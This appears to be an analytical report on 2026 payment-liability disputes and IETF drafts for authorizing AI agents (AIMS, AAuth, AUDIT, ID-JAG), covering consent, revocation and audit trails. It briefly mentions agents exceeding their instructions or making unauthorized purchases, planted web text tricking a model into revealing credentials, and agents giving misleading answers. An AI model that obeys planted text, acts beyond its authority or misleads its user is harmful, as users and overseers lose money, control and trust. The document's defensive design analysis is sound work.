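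There is no agreement on who should pay when an agent exceeds its instructions. At the panel that PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that the AI provider should. Five days later, PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the bank had made its customers responsible for agents' behaviour. Mastercard told Sataua that cardholders would have the same protections as for other card purchases. When asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorized purchase, it pointed to Verifiable Intent, which may show that an agent broke its instructions but doesn't determine who pays.

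Some banks have tried to avoid the problem by refusing agents. JPMorgan blocks an agent's purchases when a customer has given the agent their credit card details (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, 2026). A coalition of global banks has warned that agents' shopping tools could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, 2026). Lawyers expect court cases to test how existing consumer law applies (Law360, *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*). New York's financial regulator wants to preserve long-standing consumer protections as AI spreads (Pizzolato, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*, 2026), but that aim doesn't yet establish what a bank or an agent's maker owes.

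### Does liability produce stronger defaults?

An extra confirmation can prevent a wrong purchase, but it also gives the buyer another chance to give up. Let *q* be the share of purchases that are wrong and that the confirmation would catch, and *L* the company's loss from each one. Let *d* be the share of buyers who give up because of the extra step, and *m* the company's profit on a sale. The confirmation pays for itself if

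*q* × *L* > *d* × *m*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the shoe shop makes $20 on each pair, a wrong order costs it $40, and 2% of buyers give up when asked to confirm. In every 100 orders, the confirmation costs the shop two sales, or $40 in profit, so it has to catch one wrong order to break even. If the customer bears the loss, *L* is zero for the shop and the confirmation saves the shop nothing. There seems to be no public figure for how many agent purchases are lost because of an extra confirmation.

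The formula fits the companies' behaviour fairly well. A bank earns a small fee on the sneakers but might have to refund the full $199, so it has a strong reason to be strict. JPMorgan's block is stricter than any of the four schemes. Card networks and companies that make agents gain when agents buy more, and Mastercard lets cardholders decide whether to approve each purchase. But JPMorgan may have other reasons for its block, such as wanting agents to pay through channels it controls.

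Liability may also have influenced AP2 indirectly. Google's original design for AP2 doesn't make Google pay for wrong purchases, yet it requires more signatures than ACP. The documentation gives a commercial reason for this. Without clear evidence of who authorized what, banks may refuse agents' payments and users may not trust agents with money. Agent makers need the cooperation of companies that could lose money, so those companies can demand stronger protection without writing the protocol.

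Shoppers also put some pressure on companies to keep the approval step. In a survey commissioned by ACI Worldwide, only 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant make purchases without approval under conditions set in advance. More than half were uncomfortable with it buying for them at all. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, presents each purchase for final approval. People often accept in practice what they reject in a survey, so the preference for approval may fade as they get used to agents.

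Clear liability rules have changed payment security before. From October 2015, a US shop that couldn't read chip cards generally had to pay for counterfeit-card fraud that a chip reader would have prevented. Card networks could make a similar rule for agents, for instance charging the agent's provider for any disputed purchase that lacks a mandate signed with the user's own credential. Without such a rule, a company can protect itself more cheaply by making its customers responsible, as Wells Fargo did, than by requiring better proof of approval.

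## Competing proposals for agent authorization at standards bodies

Payment networks can set rules for their own members, but no single body decides how agents get permission to use calendars, databases and other ordinary services. By the time the IETF met in San Francisco in November 2026, at least three general proposals were competing. Flanagan (2026) tried to distinguish them in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, which was harder because two independent teams had chosen the name AAuth.

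The proposals differ mainly in how much of the existing system they would replace. AIMS, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, combines standards that already exist or are nearly finished. Dick Hardt's AAuth is a new protocol, while a separate draft by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, also called AAuth, extends OAuth.

### AIMS treats an agent as ordinary software

AIMS, the Agent Identity Management System, starts from the claim that an agent is a workload, the industry's term for a running piece of software. Companies already have ways to identify workloads, and Kasselman and colleagues apply them to agents. An agent that manages someone's calendar would work like this:

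1. The platform that runs the agent checks the agent and its surroundings, then gives it an identifier and a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key.
2. The user gives consent through OAuth, and the agent uses its credential to prove its identity to the authorization server.
3. The authorization server issues an access token that names both the agent and the user.
4. The calendar service takes both names into account when it decides whether to allow a request, and the log records them.

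The draft is strictest about the agent's own credentials, which must expire and be cryptographically linked to the agent's identifier. The language model must never have access to these credentials, so text planted in a web page can't trick the model into revealing them. The draft also calls permanent API keys, which many MCP servers still accept, an "antipattern".

AIMS protects access tokens less strongly than agent identities. For access tokens, it relies on RFC 9700, which recommends but does not require sender-constrained tokens. An agent with a well-protected identity could therefore still use a bearer token to access the calendar.

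AIMS had critics in the WIMSE group. At the June meeting, according to Stride and Richer, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but thought the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and didn't make clear when a company needs OAuth as well as WIMSE. In July a participant doubted that every agent is a workload, and asked whether software with only a client identifier and a shared secret would count. This objection is serious for agents on personal computers, because an employer can check a company laptop before giving its agent a credential, but a private person usually has nobody to check theirs.

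In March 2026 Kasselman and colleagues were still asking which part of the IETF should take the draft. The WIMSE chairs wanted to finish older documents first, according to their July slides for the IETF. The group has since adopted the draft, and the IETF lists the original as replaced by draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The July text was meant to become an informational document. Its MUSTs would then apply to anyone who claims to follow AIMS, without changing what OAuth or MCP requires.

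### Hardt's AAuth removes bearer tokens

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a protocol without bearer credentials, although Hardt earlier helped bring bearer tokens into OAuth. Each running agent signs every request with its own key. Agents don't have to register with a service in advance, so AAuth avoids the open registration that caused trouble for MCP.

AAuth also introduces a "person server", which represents the user and which the user chooses. Suppose the agent wants to delete a calendar event:

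1. The agent sends a signed request, and the calendar service returns a signed description of the access the agent needs.
2. The agent forwards this description to the person server and can add a reason.
3. The person server asks the user, who can question the agent before deciding.
4. If the user agrees, the person server issues a token that works only with the agent's key.
5. The agent signs the deletion request with that key, and the calendar service checks the token and the signature.

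As in the transaction challenge by Rosomakho and colleagues, the service describes the access, so the agent can't misdescribe it. The chance to question the agent is new and could help a user notice a badly planned step, but an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably give a misleading answer.

This is one of five ways to use AAuth. In the simplest, the service decides from the agent's identity alone, without a person server or anyone's consent. Hardt expects most calls to need only identity and a few sensitive operations to need a separate decision.

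For longer tasks, the user can approve a "mission", a plain-language description of the task that can come with a list of approved tools. The person server compares later requests with the mission. Hardt argues that no fixed set of permission labels can determine whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip, so someone who knows the context has to decide. The post *agent identity standardisation efforts* similarly observes that OAuth consent is usually broader than an agent needs, and that people without context end up "saying yes to everything and revoking nothing".

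But a company can delegate the decision to an AI system that applies its policy, and Hardt expects that supervision can move from people to AI without any change to the protocol. Hardt also acknowledges that AAuth can't enforce the list of approved tools, because no other party can see an agent use its local tools. The list only records what the user agreed to.

Hardt presents AAuth as something each party can adopt independently. Nothing breaks if others wait, but signatures bring little benefit until agents send them and services check them. Token Binding had the same problem. AAuth may do better because it needs no changes to browsers or TLS.

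The IETF still lists AAuth as an individual draft, which Hardt last revised on 25 September 2026. According to Flanagan, it is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, a weaker status than adoption. If the foundation adopts it, AAuth could eventually get conformance tests like those for FAPI.

### The AAuth that extends OAuth

Rosenberg and White's draft extends OAuth with a way to obtain a token for agents that talk to people by phone or text message, where there is no browser to show a consent page. The agent asks for identifying details in conversation and passes them to the authorization server, which decides whether to issue a token.

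The approach suits call centres, which already identify callers by name, address and date of birth. But these details leak often, so they are weak proof of identity, and a model may also mishear or invent them. In the July 2025 mailing-list thread *Review of draft-rosenberg-oauth-aauth-00*, a reply to Hardt pointed out that CIBA already has a user-consent step. For a caller with a suitable app, a prompt on the phone would be better evidence than a date of birth. The draft remains an individual submission.

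### How they compare on the five properties

Rosenberg and White's draft extends OAuth, so it starts from OAuth's rules. The last column of the table gives those rules without the draft's additions.

| Safety property | AIMS | Hardt's AAuth | OAuth 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen token is useless | Recommended for access tokens | Required | Recommended |
| Access is no wider than the task requires | Recommended | Optional, through scopes and missions | Recommended |
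| A person approved the exact action | Optional, at the authorization server's discretion | Optional, and an automated system may decide instead | Out of scope, since consent covers a scope |
| The user can withdraw permission | Acting on a notice is required, but subscribing to notices is optional | Included, and a server that confirms a revocation has to refuse the token | Depends on the type of token |
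| The record shows who acted for whom | Required, in tamper-evident logs | The person server keeps a log for each mission, but missions are optional | Left to each service |

AIMS also leaves out of scope how an agent turns a task into a list of permissions. This gap is important because an agent that requests more access than it needs can follow every later rule and still end up with it. AAuth's missions address the gap, but only by relying on the judgement of whoever supervises the agent.

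### AUDIT and the trail between agents

Suppose a travel agent program hands a hotel booking to a second agent, which uses a booking site that charges the user's card through a payment company. Each company's log can identify whoever called that company directly. If the hotel is in the wrong city, someone has to connect several logs in different formats to find where the mistake began.

The AUDIT proposal would create a common format for these records and a way to pass context from one service to the next. In May 2026, Kühlewind of Ericsson asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*), and Pam Dingle of Microsoft backed the request. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) sets out the technical design. Henk Birkholz works for Fraunhofer SIT,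 a German research institute.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July. The request's history gives no reason, but overlap with other groups is a plausible one. In the thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Thomas Fossati had noted "quite a lot of overlap" with WIMSE, OAuth and others, and the request listed six groups working on related technology. But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because most of those groups still existed in November, when the IETF held a session.

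The agenda for the IETF's November session focused on whether the problem needed a new group. It excluded presentations of solution drafts and set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of scope and charter. Two of the planned speakers were Rosenberg, on end users' needs, and Nick Steele, the OpenAI employee who co-wrote AIMS, on auditing audio and text. There seems to be no public record yet of the session's outcome.

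A better trail reduces privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No airline needs all of that information, but if services share an identifier for the whole task, someone may be able to combine it.

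Earlier revisions of Hardt's AAuth draft included the chain of agents behind a request in the token. Hardt removed it, reasoning that a service has no relationship with agents two or three steps back and can't evaluate them, and that the chain reveals which tools the person uses. In the current version, only the person server holds the whole chain. This keeps the details from services, but it gives the company running that server a detailed record of the person's dealings.

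AIMS requires logs to include an identifier for matching related requests, but it doesn't define how separate companies would exchange records. AUDIT could fill that gap without giving every service the full history. Each service could keep its own records in a common format and release them only in a dispute, which would be slower for investigators but much safer for users.

### ID-JAG moves consent to the employer

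An employee who connects an agent to a work calendar normally sees a consent page. Under enterprise-managed authorization, the employer makes that decision for them. The main mechanism is the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), which the OAuth working group adopted as a draft in 2025. MCP offers it through an optional extension, and AIMS lists it as a way to reach services that use different authorization servers. It works like this:

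1. The employee signs in to the agent's application through the employer's login service, which issues a signed statement of who they are.
2. The application gives this statement to the login service and asks for access to the calendar.
3. The login service checks the employer's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it returns a signed grant addressed to the calendar's authorization server.
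4. That server checks the grant and issues an access token.
5. The agent uses the token to read or change the calendar.

The employee signs in once and never has to approve the connection to the calendar. The employer can centrally approve an agent for everyone, restrict it to certain staff, or stop new connections. The login provider also benefits, because each new connection depends on its product. The calendar service can still refuse or narrow access, but it relies on the employer's login service to identify the user.

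The employee loses the chance to refuse the connection and may not know about it. Agent makers also lose the ability to enter a company one employee at a time.

This is mostly an improvement for company data. The employer owns the customer records, and an employee who clicks "allow" often has little idea what they are permitting. The case for it is weaker when a work calendar contains a medical appointment. An administrator writes the employer's policy in advance, so it does not approve an exact action in either case.

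The token names the employee as the person the agent acts for, although only the employer agreed to the connection. AIMS requires logs to include the agent, the user and the authorization decision, but it doesn't require them to show who gave consent. Someone reading the log after a mistake could easily blame an employee who was never asked.

ID-JAG doesn't suit every agent. According to the IETF's notes from the July WIMSE meeting, one presenter considered it for agents that need a user's data when they can't contact the user, and found that it didn't solve the problem. In August, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposed a different arrangement for companies that host many agents for each customer. The hosting platform signs the grant, and the service's authorization server accepts it after a one-time decision to trust that platform. This would move some control from the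 employer's login provider to the company that runs the agents. Carleton works for Anthropic, which runs such a platform.

### Who writes the drafts

AIMS began in January as *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman and Lombardo (2026), who represented two companies. By March, Kasselman and colleagues represented five, and Okta had joined by July. In *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, Ni and Liu (2026), both Huawei employees, had separately proposed using WIMSE to identify agents.

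| Draft | Authors' listed employers |
|---|---|
| AIMS forerunner, January 2026 | Defakto Security, AWS |
| AIMS, July 2026 | Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI, Okta |
| Hardt's AAuth, September 2026 | Hellō |
| AUDIT architecture, May 2026 | Ericsson, Fraunhofer SIT |
| Workload Authorization Grant, August 2026 | Anthropic |
| WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents, February 2026 | Huawei (both authors) |

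The table shows which companies paid people to do this work. The identity and security vendors behind AIMS benefit from a plan that builds on standards their products already support. Okta and Ping Identity also employ people who co-wrote ID-JAG, and ID-JAG would make the two companies' login services more important. Hardt's company, Hellō, runs an identity service and might benefit if people need person servers.

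The table can't show who asked for or opposed a particular rule. For example, AIMS's rule against relying on local confirmations sends more approvals through products like Okta's, but there is also a good security reason for it. The author list doesn't show which consideration mattered more.

It also leaves out other kinds of influence. Pieter Kasselman, the first author of AIMS, co-chairs the WIMSE group with Justin Richer, who announced at a July meeting that a call for adoption would follow. A participant at that meeting pointed out that an earlier draft had proposed something similar. The notes give no reason why AIMS succeeded where that draft had not. AIMS may have had better-connected authors, but it also covers more of the problem than a draft about agent identity alone.

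In the published notes from June and July, no one objects to a protection on the grounds that it would cost a company money or customers. The recorded complaints about AIMS were about definitions, scope and the group's backlog. Such notes are brief, and companies rarely announce a commercial motive, so this is only weak evidence that vendor interests were not a cause.

### NIST as a possible enforcer

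NIST can't make private companies adopt a protocol, but its guidelines apply to federal agencies, as they did for TLS 1.3, and those agencies buy a great deal of software. In February 2026 NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk on 10 November about the feedback and NIST's next steps.

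NIST could choose among the competing drafts and make some of their recommendations conditions for selling to the government, much as banking regulators did with FAPI. It could also build and test combinations of products, as it did for monitoring TLS 1.3 traffic. A concept paper does neither, and most of the drafts are unfinished.

### Whether to move faster

The argument for moving quickly is that companies don't wait for a standard before building their own versions. The June notes by Stride and Richer link to documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, a data company, for letting workloads connect without permanent keys. In July Richer observed that three such implementations, probably the same ones, differed. Each additional version gives developers more work and more chances to make a security mistake.

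Other standards bodies are also drafting proposals. In June the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced two drafts from its AuthZEN group. One covers actions that a policy can't allow until a further step, such as an approval, is complete. The transaction challenge at the IETF addresses a similar problem. The other draft covers permission to use MCP tools. Proponents who can't get a proposal through one body can take it to another, as the banks did with ETSI.

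The argument for waiting is that these designs are still changing. A large service that had deployed an early revision of AAuth might now depend on the chain of agents that Hardt has since removed from the token. Many MCP servers still support open registration, which MCP no longer recommends. AIMS relies on several WIMSE documents that were unfinished in July, so developers who adopted it earlier would not have had a complete system.

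Missions, shared audit records and mid-task approvals are new enough that a firm choice now could easily be wrong. For key-bound tokens, OAuth already has two finished methods, mutual TLS and DPoP. AIMS nevertheless only recommends key-bound access tokens, while it requires (with a MUST) that mid-task confirmations be tied to the authorization server, even though no well-suited protocol for this is finished yet.
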